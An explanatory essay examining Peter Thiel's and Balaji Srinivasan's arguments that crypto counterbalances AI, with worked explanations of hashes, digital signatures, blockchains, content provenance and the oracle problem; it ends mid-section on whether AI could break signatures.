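# Crypto as a counterweight to AI: the arguments of Peter Thiel and Balaji Srinivasan

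## The two claims and the cryptography behind them

Crypto means blockchains and the coins and services that run on them. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep together, using shared rules to agree on each new entry. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, is the best-known example. Artificial intelligence (AI) developed separately, but some people who invest in both think that the two have opposing effects, and that crypto might offset some of the harm AI does. The investor Peter Thiel said in 2018 that "crypto is libertarian and AI is communist", a claim about who holds power. Since 2023 another investor, Balaji Srinivasan, has said in various words that AI makes everything fake and crypto makes it real again, which is a claim about how people can tell what to believe.

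### Thiel's slogan

Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal and then Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to governments and companies. He still chairs Palantir's board, and he and two fellow founders control just under half of the shareholder votes, according to Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026). He also co-founded the venture capital firm Founders Fund, which made about $1.8 billion by selling most of its cryptocurrency by March 2022, at the end of an eight-year bet, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) reported. A month later, Thiel praised Bitcoin on stage in Miami. The firm had therefore still held its coins when he first used the slogan. Its largest investments are now in AI. It spent a $4.6 billion fund on seven start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI Stoke Brisk Pace of VC Fundraising*.

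The slogan comes from a debate at Stanford University on 31 January 2018 between Thiel and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a friend since they met in a philosophy class as students. The historian Niall Ferguson moderated, and the theme was "Technology and Politics". Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* gives the line as "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist", though some press accounts drop the "and". The trade blog CTOvision has a fuller version, in which Thiel first said "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing" and then offered the political labels as a more ideological way of putting it. The blog is not entirely reliable, since it also credits Thiel with a remark that Stanford News attributes to Hoffman, but the longer wording fits what Thiel has said since. Hoffman broadly agreed and suggested different labels.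 According to crypto.news' *Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman*, he called crypto "anarchy" and AI "the rule of law".

Thiel has repeated the line for years, usually in a softer form. In a talk at the technology conference COSM, which Mind Matters (2021) transcribed, he made it conditional: "If crypto is libertarian, then AI is communist". He complained that people happily say the first half but never the second. He explained the line most clearly to the radio host Hugh Hewitt (2023) in *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines*. Cryptocurrencies, he said, are a way to decentralise money, whereas AI is "a technology to centralize data, to monitor data". He added that technology is in some ways neutral and that much depends on how people use it, so he is claiming only a tendency, which people could resist.

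### Srinivasan's slogan

Srinivasan trained as an electrical engineer at Stanford and co-founded several companies, including the genetic-testing firm Counsyl and the paid-email service Earn.com. The crypto exchange Coinbase bought Earn.com, and he became Coinbase's chief technology officer. He has also been a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). His speaker's biography in Bitcoin Asia's *How AI & Bitcoin Are Upending The World As We Know It* lists early investments in Bitcoin, Ethereum, Solana, Chainlink and five other crypto protocols, and in dozens of companies, including the AI firms Perplexity and Replit. He stands to profit if the world comes to depend on blockchains for proof.

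Srinivasan's claim goes back at least to autumn 2023, when he gave a talk called "AI Makes Everything Easy to Fake – Crypto Makes it Hard Again" at SmartCon, a conference about Chainlink, a network that supplies blockchains with outside data. Chainlink Today notes that he was an adviser to Chainlink Labs. He showed an AI-made picture of Donald Trump under arrest and said that people could still catch such fakes by looking at the fingers, but that this would not last. He thought it would be better for the source of a picture to sign it cryptographically. A translated text of the talk, *Eight Use Cases Interpreting How Crypto Rebuilds Trust in the AI Era* (Srinivasan, 2023), already contains the phrase "real again", though the translation may not preserve his exact words. In October 2023, the blogger Preston Byrne began a six-part series with *My thesis* (Byrne, 2023) on the idea that "AI breaks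 the world; crypto fixes it".

In June 2024, Srinivasan worded the contrast differently because he was answering a question about money rather than fakes. Emad Mostaque, the former head of the AI company Stability AI, had asked what money would look like in a world full of robots and AI agents. Srinivasan answered that AI is "digital abundance" and crypto "digital scarcity", BeInCrypto reported. SuperAI's *Decentralized AI* (2024) summarises a talk from that year in which he connected the two themes, describing AI as probabilistic and abundant and crypto as deterministic and scarce. AI is probabilistic in that a model produces a likely answer, which may be wrong and may differ from one attempt to the next. A deterministic system gives the same result every time, so anyone can rerun the calculation and compare results.

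In a list of thoughts from June 2025, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on AI*, Srinivasan writes that AI can get past captchas (the puzzles websites use to try to keep out bots) but "can't fake onchain balances", meaning the holdings that a blockchain records. He concludes that "crypto is roughly what AI can't do". The present slogan, "AI makes everything fake, and crypto makes it real again", followed on 28 November 2025, when a16z posted a clip from its podcast. U.Today's *Crypto vs AI* (2025) reproduces the post. *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, on Srinivasan's own site, has almost the same sentence, with "but" instead of "and".

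"Real again" is a much stronger claim than "hard again" because it means that something is what it appears to be, not just that it is expensive to forge.

### A photograph on a blockchain

To see what Srinivasan has in mind, suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. She wants any stranger, years from now, to be able to check that a copy is hers and nobody has altered it.

She starts with a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the file. Her software runs the picture through a public formula such as SHA-256, which Bitcoin also uses and which produces 256 ones and zeros whatever the size of the file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one pixel flips roughly half of the digits in an unpredictable pattern. Different files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but there are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, a number with 78 digits,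 so finding a matching pair by trial and error is hopeless. No one can feasibly rebuild the picture from the hash either, so she can publish the hash and keep the picture private.

But anyone can compute a hash, so the hash alone does not connect the picture with her. To make that connection, she needs a *private key*, a very large random number *k* that she keeps secret. Her software uses it to compute a matching public key, *K*, which she gives to everybody. In Bitcoin's version, *K* = *kG*, where *G* is a fixed point on a certain curve and *kG* means adding that point to itself *k* times under a special rule for addition. Shortcuts let her software compute *K* from *k* in a few hundred operations. Computing *k* from *K* takes an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps by the best published general methods, which is far too many to carry out. Nobody has proved that a faster method cannot exist,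 so the whole system rests on the assumption that no attacker has one.

With the private key she can make a *digital signature*, a code that anyone can check and that only the holder of the key should be able to make. One kind, the Schnorr signature, is short enough to write out. Call the picture's hash *m*. She picks a fresh secret random number *r* and computes three things:

- *R* = *rG*
- *e* = the hash of *R*, *K* and *m* together
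- *s* = *r* + *ek*

The signature is the pair *R* and *s*. A stranger who has the picture and her public key can compute *e* and then test whether *sG* equals *R* + *eK*. For a genuine signature it does, because *sG* = (*r* + *ek*)*G* = *rG* + *e*(*kG*). The stranger never learns *k*, because *s* combines it with the unknown *r*. Because *e* depends on *m*, nobody can frame her by copying her signature from this picture to another, since the copied signature would fail the test.

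The signature doesn't prove when she signed the picture, as she could sign it today and claim to have done it last year. So she sends the hash and the signature to a blockchain and pays a small fee in its coin. The computers that run the blockchain gather new entries into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the block before it. If somebody changed an old entry, that block's hash would change, then the next block's, and so on up to the present, and the other computers would reject the result. Bitcoin also requires an enormous amount of calculation to produce each block, so a forger would have to redo all the work since her entry and then overtake the computers adding new blocks. Srinivasan therefore called such a record "very expensive to rewind" in *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

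Ten years later a stranger finds the picture and hashes his copy. He looks for the same hash on the blockchain and tests the signature against her public key. If both checks pass, he knows that his copy matches her file bit for bit and that whoever held that key signed it no later than the date of the block. He still does not know whether the street was really flooded. If a website has compressed the picture, the hash will not match, even though nobody meant any harm.

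He also needs to know whose key it is. Srinivasan suggests using the Ethereum Name Service for this, which links readable names to keys on the Ethereum blockchain. Byrne compares such uses of blockchains to certificate authorities, the organisations that confirm which keys belong to which websites.

Another tool deals with edited pictures. Suppose the flooded street has a child in it, and the photographer wants to publish a version with the face blurred. The blurred file has a different hash, so the old signature no longer matches, and showing the original would reveal the face. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The photographer could use one to prove that she has a file whose hash is the one on the blockchain, and that blurring one patch of it gives the published picture. Roughly speaking, many such systems turn the whole calculation into equations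 and test them at random points, where a false claim has only a tiny chance of passing. The proof is quick to check but slow to make, and in the same podcast, recorded in December 2023, Srinivasan granted that making one still took a lot of computing. In April 2026 he devoted an episode of his own podcast, Network School's *The Only Defense Against AI with Uma Roy* (2026), to these proofs, with a guest whose company builds software for making them.

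### Three meanings of "crypto"

The photographer used three different things that people call crypto in conversation, which makes them easy to confuse. The hash, the signature and the zero-knowledge proof are *cryptography*, the mathematics of keeping data secret and of proving who made it and that it is unchanged. The dated public record is a *blockchain*. She paid the fee in *coins*, which are entries in that record that people buy and sell. Kathleen Breitman (2023), a co-founder of the blockchain Tezos, describes cryptocurrency as "accounting software", which is about right for coins.

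Cryptography would still work if every coin became worthless, because a digital signature has no market price. The padlock in a web browser already depends on signatures, and nobody needs a coin to use it. The New York politician Alex Bores wants to use cryptography against deepfakes (AI-made pictures and recordings of real people) too. He told a podcast that the problem is solvable with the sort of cryptography that made online banking possible in the 1990s, Fortune (2025) reported. A coin does depend on its price, since it has failed as money if nobody will pay for it. Blockchains are somewhere in between. Bitcoin, for example, pays the people who run it in bitcoins, and most of them would presumably switch their machines off if bitcoins were worthless.

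Thiel's slogan is about coins, and he explained it to Hewitt as a point about decentralising money. Srinivasan uses "crypto" in all three senses. He means the mathematics when he writes that AI cannot solve "cryptographic equations", and blockchains when he discusses on-chain balances. He means coins when he proposes, as he did at SmartCon, that websites charge visitors a small fee or require a deposit, so that running a thousand bots becomes expensive.

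He does have a reason for treating the three as a package. Signatures are only useful if people keep their private keys both secret and within reach, and for years, he told The Cognitive Revolution, cryptographers got nowhere by nagging them to do it. A key written down and locked in a box stays secret, but an owner who loses the box loses the use of the key as well. A key on a public web page is never lost, but it isn't secret either. Then came coins. Someone whose key controls money loses that money if the key leaks and also if it disappears, so people finally had a motive to look after their keys, and by his count hundreds of millions now do. On this account coins are what put cryptography into ordinary people's hands. (The browser padlock did not do that, because the keys behind it belong to websites and not to the people who visit them.)

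### Two independent arguments

Thiel argues that AI gives more power to whoever already controls the most data and computers, while crypto takes power over money away from central institutions. Srinivasan argues that AI can forge almost any text, picture or voice, but it cannot rewrite a blockchain or forge a digital signature without the private key. People can therefore rely on what somebody has signed and recorded, he says.

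The two arguments are independent. If everyone ran a powerful AI model on a laptop at home, Thiel would be wrong about AI, but fakes would be everywhere and Srinivasan's case would be as strong as ever. Thiel would be right if one government owned all the useful AI and used it only to watch people, but signed photographs would not help because the government would not be faking anything. Srinivasan's view is nearer to the first scenario, since he thinks AI is currently spreading power around.

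## Thiel's argument: AI concentrates power and crypto disperses it

Thiel made this argument most fully in a 2019 talk at COSM, which he framed as a review of *Life after Google* by George Gilder, his host. Mind Matters' *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel* has the transcript. In 1969, Thiel said, people expected a few large computers, owned by a few large companies and governments, to run everything. In 1999 they expected the internet to disperse power. By 2019 they again expected centralisation, this time under Google and "Google-like governments". Because the 1969 and 1999 predictions had both been wrong, he thought the trend might reverse again, towards decentralisation and privacy.

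Two bad forecasts are weak evidence that the next will also be wrong, and calling the pattern a pendulum doesn't explain it. There is more of an argument behind Thiel's slogan. He called AI communist because it is centralised and "the computer knows more about you, than you know about yourself". His evidence was that Communist China loves AI and dislikes crypto. He was more specific that November in a lecture to the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, where Boing Boing quotes him as saying that the main uses of AI people talked about were "using large data to sort of monitor people".

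Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument goes:

1. AI gives more power to large organisations, above all those that hold a lot of data about people.
2. Crypto takes power away from large organisations.
3. So crypto can offset what AI does.

Thiel only hinted at the conclusion, and he qualified it heavily. He told the COSM audience that the outcome was "not deterministic" and depended on what people chose to build. He also thought any swing back would be slow, because technology in general had slowed down. When Gilder asked about the antitrust cases against the big technology companies, Thiel said he had to be careful because he sat on Facebook's board. He answered that the likeliest alternative to Silicon Valley was "even more centralization" under companies controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, and that "crypto anarchist decentralization" was perhaps not the practical alternative.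 So even in 2019, he was hopeful about crypto but didn't expect it to win by default.

### Hoffman's reply and Thiel's later views

Hoffman answered at Stanford that crypto is "anarchy" and AI "the rule of law", though only crypto.news reports the remark. He accepts Thiel's description of the two technologies but prefers AI. He has a point about crypto, because if a thief gets hold of someone's private key, no bank can cancel the payment, and a court can order the coins returned only if somebody finds the thief. But the rule of law also means that the law binds the people in charge, and an AI system that watches a whole population does nothing to bring that about. According to Stanford News, Hoffman acknowledged that authoritarian governments had learned to "game" technology, and described himself as "optimistic, but not utopian" about stopping them.

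Thiel has since become less sure about China. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) transcribes part of his conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, in which he suggested that the Party might hold AI back because AI could weaken its control. He compared this with the Party's treatment of Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and other internet bosses. He said consumer internet companies might have offered the Party an 80% chance of more control and a 20% risk of losing it, and perhaps 20% was too much. He didn't fully believe this theory, but if it is right, the claim that "China loves AI" is too simple.

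In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), Thiel said that AI still seems "very concentrated on bigger companies" and that a few of them might capture most of the returns. He added that a society with no other source of growth would be out of its mind to refuse AI. He mentioned crypto only in a list of the few fields that had made progress. He had also sounded lukewarm about crypto at the Aspen Ideas Festival in 2024, where he said he still held some bitcoin but doubted that the price would rise dramatically, according to The Block's *Peter Thiel continues holding Bitcoin despite reservations*.

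His main worry now is regulation. Walters (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, reported that at the same festival in June 2026 he accused Pope Leo XIV of inadvertently serving China by calling for AI regulation. According to the National Catholic Reporter, he reasoned that the pope's encyclical on AI would slow only the American side of the race. In an essay published that July in the religious journal *First Things*, he and Sam Wolfe imagine the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who uses fear of AI and other dangers to justify worldwide controls. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that this describes "everyone who would constrain his portfolio".

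Thiel has called AI communist, and has also said that people who want to restrain it are helping the communists. These views can fit together, though they seem at odds. Someone who thinks that AI centralises power, and that China will build it anyway, may prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, which was roughly Thiel's answer to Gilder. But on this view the counterweight to Chinese AI is American AI, and crypto plays very little part.

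### Does AI centralise power?

When Thiel coined the slogan, "AI" usually meant software that found patterns in large collections of personal data. He told The Spectator that in 2017 the investor Kai-Fu Lee could define AI as "low-tech, big data machine learning", but that the revolution in 2022 turned out to be language models. These models learn mostly from text that many companies can collect, so owning a search engine or a social network matters less than it did.

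Chris Dixon, who runs the crypto arm of a16z, also has doubts about the data advantage. In *AI, Crypto, and Building the Next Internet with a16z’s Chris Dixon* (George and Dixon, 2025), he and fellow investor George agree that chatbots haven't benefited much from a data network effect, in which a product improves because more people use it. Most of what people type does little to improve the model, and users can easily switch to a rival.

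Money is a more serious barrier. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) it is trained on. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a year later, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, thirteen times as many, and cost about $490 million. Few organisations can spend that much on one model. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from just three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

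Srinivasan, by contrast, calls AI "empirically decentralizing" for three reasons: there are a great many AI companies, small teams can do much more with AI tools, and good open models keep appearing. He expects a balance of power among many strong models, each run by people, with no single machine in charge.

The number of companies matters because customers can bargain by threatening to switch, but a handful of rivals is still an oligopoly. Small teams have gained too, though most rent their model from a large company that can raise the price or close their accounts.

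Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are his best evidence. Once people have copies, the developer can't take them back. The best ones are only some months behind the leading closed models, so a capability that only a few companies have in spring may be available to anyone with enough hardware by winter. They also come from Chinese labs, so China, which Thiel cites as proof that AI is communist, now supplies much of the AI that nobody can switch off. In early 2025, Dixon worried that this supply was "a little fragile". A company has to pay to train each new model and then give it away, and it can stop whenever it likes.

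Thiel is right about who makes the most capable AI, and Srinivasan is largely right about who gets to use it, but neither point settles the question of surveillance. A government can recognise faces in a crowd without the world's best model if it has cameras and records. Governments have these and individuals don't, even if a dissident can run a model on a laptop. For this use of AI, the argument about data is as strong as it was in 2018. Boing Boing found the warning hard to take from a founder of Palantir, whose customers include the US immigration authorities, but Thiel could still be right.

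### Does crypto decentralise power?

The case for crypto starts from its design. Nobody can spend a person's coins without the private key, and the software is open to all. Unlike a bank's customers, users who dislike a decision can copy the whole system and carry on under their own rules. Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin this way, and Ethereum Classic from Ethereum, as crypto.news points out.

Counting the parties that control a blockchain gives a partial measure of whether it disperses power as designed. In 2017 Srinivasan and Leland Lee proposed the *Nakamoto coefficient*, named after Bitcoin's unknown inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto. It is the smallest number of parties that together control more than half of something, such as a blockchain's computing power. If the largest group of miners has 30% of that power and the next largest has 25%, the coefficient is 2, because neither has a majority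 alone but together they have 55%. A higher coefficient means that more parties would have to collude to gain majority control.

Bitcoin miners mostly work in pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards so that each miner's income is steadier. Through much of 2025, Foundry USA had around 30% of Bitcoin's computing power, AntPool somewhat under 20%, and ViaBTC a little over 10%, which gives a coefficient of 3. Together, these three pools could have blocked payments or reversed recent ones, but they could not have spent other people's coins.

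Ethereum uses *staking* instead of mining. Users lock up coins as a deposit and vote on new blocks in proportion to their stake. Anyone with more than a third of the total stake can stop the network from finalising blocks, so an attacker doesn't need a majority. In 2025 the staking service Lido held about a quarter and the exchange Coinbase around a tenth, so together they were near that threshold. However, Lido divides its stake among dozens of separate operators, and Ethereum looks much more dispersed if each is counted individually.

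By this crude count of three pools and three companies, Bitcoin mining is about as concentrated as the making of frontier AI. But a pool usually doesn't own the machines, so miners can move theirs to another pool, whereas people who leave OpenAI can't take a share of its data centres with them. When a pool called GHash.io approached half of Bitcoin's computing power in 2014, miners left it and its share fell.

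Thiel has his own reasons for doubt. Answering another of Gilder's questions, he said he had started PayPal to free people's money from central banks, and that this part of the plan "turned out to be quite hard to do". Electronic money was decentralising in theory, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it made payments easier for the state to track. He also described an early gold-backed digital currency with servers in Iceland, Dubai and elsewhere. The American authorities still shut it down, because they could find the company behind it. He thought Bitcoin had survived partly because nobody knew whom to arrest.

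That protects Bitcoin better than it protects the people who use it. Many of them leave their coins with an exchange or buy shares in a bitcoin fund, so the private keys are held by a company that governments know how to find.

### How crypto might check AI

Even if both premises are largely true, crypto still has to counter the kind of power that AI gives, and the most obvious way is through money. A government that can freeze bank accounts has power over its critics, and AI makes it easier to pick out whose accounts to freeze. Someone who holds bitcoin and keeps the private key safe can still make and receive payments.

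However, every Bitcoin transaction is public. The record omits names, but once an exchange has identified a customer, investigators can trace that customer's coins, and pattern-finding software is good at this. A public blockchain can therefore add to the data that Thiel worries about. Some cryptocurrencies hide payment details, but far fewer people use them.

The coin most people have adopted instead is the stablecoin, which an issuer promises to exchange for a dollar or another ordinary currency. In Conversations with Tyler's *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet* (2025), Dixon put stablecoin transactions at $3.5 trillion in a single month. Stablecoins may well be cheap and convenient, but they are not money outside state control, because a US law passed later that year requires issuers to be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order.

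Dixon proposes a different route. He told the same podcast that AI, "left unchecked on its current trajectory", would probably favour companies with a lot of data and capital, and he called blockchains "a potential counterbalancing force". In his account, nobody owned the early web's basic systems for publishing and email, but companies such as YouTube won people over because they could raise money and give away expensive services like video hosting. Once users had joined, these companies could keep a large share of the revenue. YouTube keeps about half of the advertising money. Dixon argues that a blockchain can subsidise a network in the same way, using a treasury of coins controlled by published code, without a company that can later take a cut.

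He thinks AI makes this more urgent, because chatbots answer questions using material from websites but send those sites few visitors. In the conversation with George, he asked what would happen to everyone else's sites if people got their answers from three to five AI systems. One of his investments, Story Protocol, lets artists register a work on a blockchain with terms attached, such as a 10% share of whatever anyone earns by remixing it. Another, Gensyn, is building a market where people rent out spare computing power for AI.

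The economist Tyler Cowen, who hosts Conversations with Tyler, was not persuaded. He said that anyone is free to start a decentralised service, yet nobody had recommended one to him in at least five years, and he had disliked the last one he tried, the social network Mastodon. Dixon conceded that blockchains had succeeded "mostly in financial applications" and that decentralised social networks might already have lost. His best example outside finance is Helium, a phone network whose users install the transmitters at home and earn coins for it. He says it charges about $20 a month where Verizon charges $70. Helium shows that coins can get people to build something large together, but it is weaker evidence that crypto can act as a counterweight to AI, because what they built is not an AI model.

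A few groups have tried that. Training normally happens in one place because thousands of chips must exchange their results after every small step, and ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around the problem called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used the method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens with computers on three continents. Its next model, INTELLECT-2, came out in 2025 with 32 billion parameters, but it started from a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained.

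The largest training run of this kind up to March 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join or leave during training, and a blockchain recorded contributions and paid for them in coins. The model is the closest example so far of AI built through crypto. By the rule of thumb above, training it took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4, which had come out about eight months earlier.

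The gap does not seem to be closing, either. Covenant-72B took about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 had sixteen months earlier. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used to train frontier models grows by a factor of four to five each year, or six to nine over sixteen months. Two runs are too few to show a trend, and better methods could narrow the gap. For now, anyone who wants powerful AI outside the control of the big American labs will do much better to download an open-weight model, which doesn't require a blockchain.

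### Is AI communist?

Something can be centralised without being communist. Communism, at least in theory, means common ownership of the means of production, whereas private investors own most of the leading AI companies. Boing Boing made a similar objection, asking what surveillance had to do with a revolutionary party working towards a classless society.

Thiel's answer in the Manhattan Institute lecture was narrower than the slogan. He said AI could make communism work politically, though perhaps not economically, and he called this Leninist. He means a ruling party could know enough about everyone to stay in power. The fear is reasonable, but "authoritarian" would describe it better, since a military dictator or a king could use the same tools.

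The argument also has an economic version, though it is doubtful. A standard objection to central planning is that no office can gather all the scattered knowledge that prices reflect, but crypto.news suggests that a clever AI could help a state by forecasting, for example, its potato harvest. Thiel did not claim that this would make a planned economy work.

"Libertarian" has similar problems as a label for crypto. In October 2019, weeks before Thiel told the Manhattan Institute that China hates crypto, Xi Jinping urged his country to take a lead in blockchain technology. Two years later China banned cryptocurrency trading and mining, because its government wanted only shared records that it could supervise. In March 2025, by contrast, President Trump ordered the United States government to hold the bitcoin it had seized from criminals in a strategic reserve.

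## Srinivasan's argument: AI can fake content but not cryptographic records

Srinivasan begins by arguing that AI has made it very easy to produce a picture, an essay or a job application, but somebody still has to check whether the result is good or true, and there is now far more to check. He discussed this in Torenberg and Srinivasan (2026), *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification*, an a16z podcast episode. One way to cope is what he calls the "trusted tribe", in which companies deal mostly with people they already know, as he thinks they do on the Chinese internet. Cryptographic proof would let strangers deal with each other too.

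The whole argument has four steps:

1. AI makes content cheap to produce and expensive to check.
2. AI is probabilistic, whereas cryptography is deterministic: a signature passes the test or fails it.
3. So AI cannot forge signatures or rewrite a blockchain. It "can't fake onchain balances".
4. So people should prove important facts on-chain instead of asking others to take their word.

Step 1 is mostly right, though checking whether an image is good is different from checking whether it is real. Srinivasan also writes that AI is better at images than at text, because people can check an image by eye but have to read text through. That is true of quality, since a designer can see at once whether a logo looks good. But nobody can tell at a glance whether a photograph shows something that happened, and looking helps less as the models improve.

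### From cryptohistory to "prove correct"

Step 4 predates the slogan about fakes. In his book *The Network State* (2022), Srinivasan used the word "cryptohistory" for history that anyone can check cryptographically. His model was Bitcoin, where anyone can download the record of every payment since January 2009 and check whether each was valid. A historian of Rome, by contrast, depends on which documents survived and who copied them.

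He wanted to do the same for other events. Sensors, companies and eyewitnesses would post signed and dated entries, which would together form a "ledger of record" in place of a "newspaper of record" such as The New York Times. Journalists would still write stories, but readers could check the entries they were based on.

By April 2026 Srinivasan was telling people to "prove correct, not just go direct". "Going direct" is Silicon Valley's phrase for executives publishing their own posts and podcasts instead of talking to reporters. Going direct doesn't help the audience much if the executive is lying or the video is fake. In Torenberg, Jaffee and Srinivasan (2026), *Balaji Srinivasan*, he and his hosts discussed how synthetic content is breaking hiring and journalism, and how on-chain data might restore trust.

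Cryptographic proof works very well for some facts. A crypto exchange can prove that it controls 10,000 bitcoins by signing a message with the private keys. It can't prove in the same way that it owes its customers only 9,000, because it may have debts that aren't recorded on a blockchain.

### Keys for robots

Srinivasan goes much further in *All Property Becomes Cryptography*, where he predicts that people will secure at least 99% of everything valuable on-chain. One enthusiast has already built his first example, a front door that opens for whoever owns a certain name on Ethereum. He extends the idea to cars, cranes, drones and humanoid robots, which would start only with a signature from the owner's key, but not to food or shirts. His reason is that hackers repeatedly get into the Pentagon's systems but not into large public blockchains.

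This would help against impersonation, because an AI that imitated the owner's voice perfectly still couldn't give the robot an order. But the robot's own computer has to check the signature, and someone who breaks into that computer can switch the check off. A signature also doesn't control how the robot's AI carries out a genuine order.

Thieves have already got round a secure blockchain. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit without breaking any of Ethereum's cryptography. They tampered with the web page where staff approved transfers, so the staff signed something different from what they saw on screen. Hackers could take over a fleet of drones in the same way.

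A commenter on the essay objected that enforcement is not the same as legitimacy, and that somebody still has to interpret the awkward cases. For example, if a court awards a house to one member of a divorced couple, the lock will still open for whoever has the key. Another commenter asked what the fee would be for opening the front door.

### The oracle problem

Suppose the photographer's street never flooded. She staged the scene with a hose, or asked an AI model for a picture of it, then signed the file and recorded its hash as before. A stranger's checks would still pass, because they cover only whose key signed the file, by what date, and whether it has changed since. They don't show whether the street flooded, or even whether a camera took the picture.

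This is the *oracle problem*. A blockchain cannot check whether the information people enter about the outside world is true. On-chain balances avoid the problem because they exist only as entries in the record and don't describe anything outside it, such as a flood. We can therefore learn less about photographs from balances, Srinivasan's favourite example, than from his other examples.

Srinivasan answers that devices should sign data at the source, before anyone can tamper with it, and that people should then compare many independent feeds.

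Signing photos inside the camera makes faking harder, but people have beaten it before. In 2010 the Russian company ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from Canon cameras and published fakes that Canon's software accepted as genuine, including one of an astronaut with a Soviet flag on the Moon. Modern chips protect keys better, but a faker can still use an untampered camera to photograph a very good screen or a staged scene, and the signature will be valid.

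Comparing feeds is the stronger part of his answer. Suppose nine witnesses each get a fact wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that five or more are wrong is about 0.09%. If all nine copied one news report with the same error rate, it is 10%. Chainlink, which Srinivasan has advised, uses this principle to supply blockchains with prices. Many computers each report a price and the system takes the median, so a cheat has to corrupt about half of them. This works well for the price of a coin, which many exchanges publish all day. It works less well for an event on a street, which may have had only one witness, because AI can invent a hundred more, each with a private key and a photograph.

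People sometimes can't settle a fact even when the feeds agree. In 2025 users of Polymarket, a betting site that runs on a blockchain, traded more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. In June he wore a black jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit. Nobody thought the many photographs were fake, but people disagreed about whether the outfit was a suit. Holders of a coin called UMA settled the bet by voting that it wasn't.

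With good sensors and many witnesses, Srinivasan's ledger would make it hard, but not impossible, to lie about the world. It would therefore support his 2023 slogan, "hard again", but not "real again".

### Signatures without a blockchain

Much of what Srinivasan wants already exists without cryptocurrency. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others set up the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes a standard for labels called Content Credentials. A camera or AI image generator attaches a signed note to the file, with the file's hash and a statement of what made it. When somebody edits the picture, the editing program adds another signed note that refers to the first. Certificate authorities vouch for the signing keys.

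Leica, Sony and Nikon have put the system into cameras. Google built it into the Pixel 10 phone in 2025, and OpenAI attached the labels to videos from its generator Sora. In September 2025, however, a photographer found that he could get a Nikon Z6III to sign a picture it had not taken by using the mode that overlays one exposure on another. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates, so photographers who had used it honestly also lost their proof.

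The platforms are a bigger obstacle. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a labelled Sora video to eight social networks. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look. That month California passed a law requiring large platforms to show such labels from January 2027. Until labels are common, a missing one means very little, because most genuine pictures have never had one and a faker can strip it out.

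C2PA also requires viewers to trust the editing program's record of what it changed. Zero-knowledge proofs, like the one for the blurred face, can remove that requirement. In 2024 Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh published VerITAS, which makes such proofs for permitted edits such as cropping and blurring. It doesn't need a blockchain either. For a 30-megapixel photograph from a camera, making the proof took about thirteen minutes and cost 54 cents in rented computing, and checking it took less than a second. A newspaper could accept that time and cost, though someone posting holiday pictures probably wouldn't.

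A blockchain mainly adds a date that does not depend on one company. C2PA software can get a date from a time-stamping service, which signs the hash together with the time, but then everyone has to trust the service and its key. Using a blockchain instead can be very cheap. Software hashes the fingerprints of a million pictures in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on for twenty rounds until one hash is left. Only that last hash goes on the blockchain. Each owner keeps twenty other hashes, which are enough to show that their picture was in the batch.

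The idea is older than Bitcoin. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta worked it out in the early 1990s, and since 1995 their company Surety has printed a hash every week among the small ads of The New York Times. To backdate a document, a forger would have to replace old newspapers in libraries around the world. Bitcoin's inventor cited three of Haber and Stornetta's papers.

A blockchain is most useful where people have good reason to distrust every institution that could keep the record. In 2022 the Starling Lab, a research centre at Stanford and the University of Southern California, used several blockchains to register evidence of attacks on Ukrainian schools before sending it to the International Criminal Court. Most people who want to authenticate a picture have no such reason for distrust and could use an ordinary time-stamping service.

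### Can AI break the signatures?

So far the signatures have held up. Srinivasan writes that AI "(provably)" can't solve cryptographic equations, but nobody has proved this. A proof that it is hard to compute the private key *k* from the public key *K* would also prove that P ≠ NP, a major unsolved problem in mathematics, because anyone can quickly check a guess at *k*. People trust elliptic curves, which Bitcoin uses for its keys, because mathematicians have looked for a fast attack for forty years without finding one.

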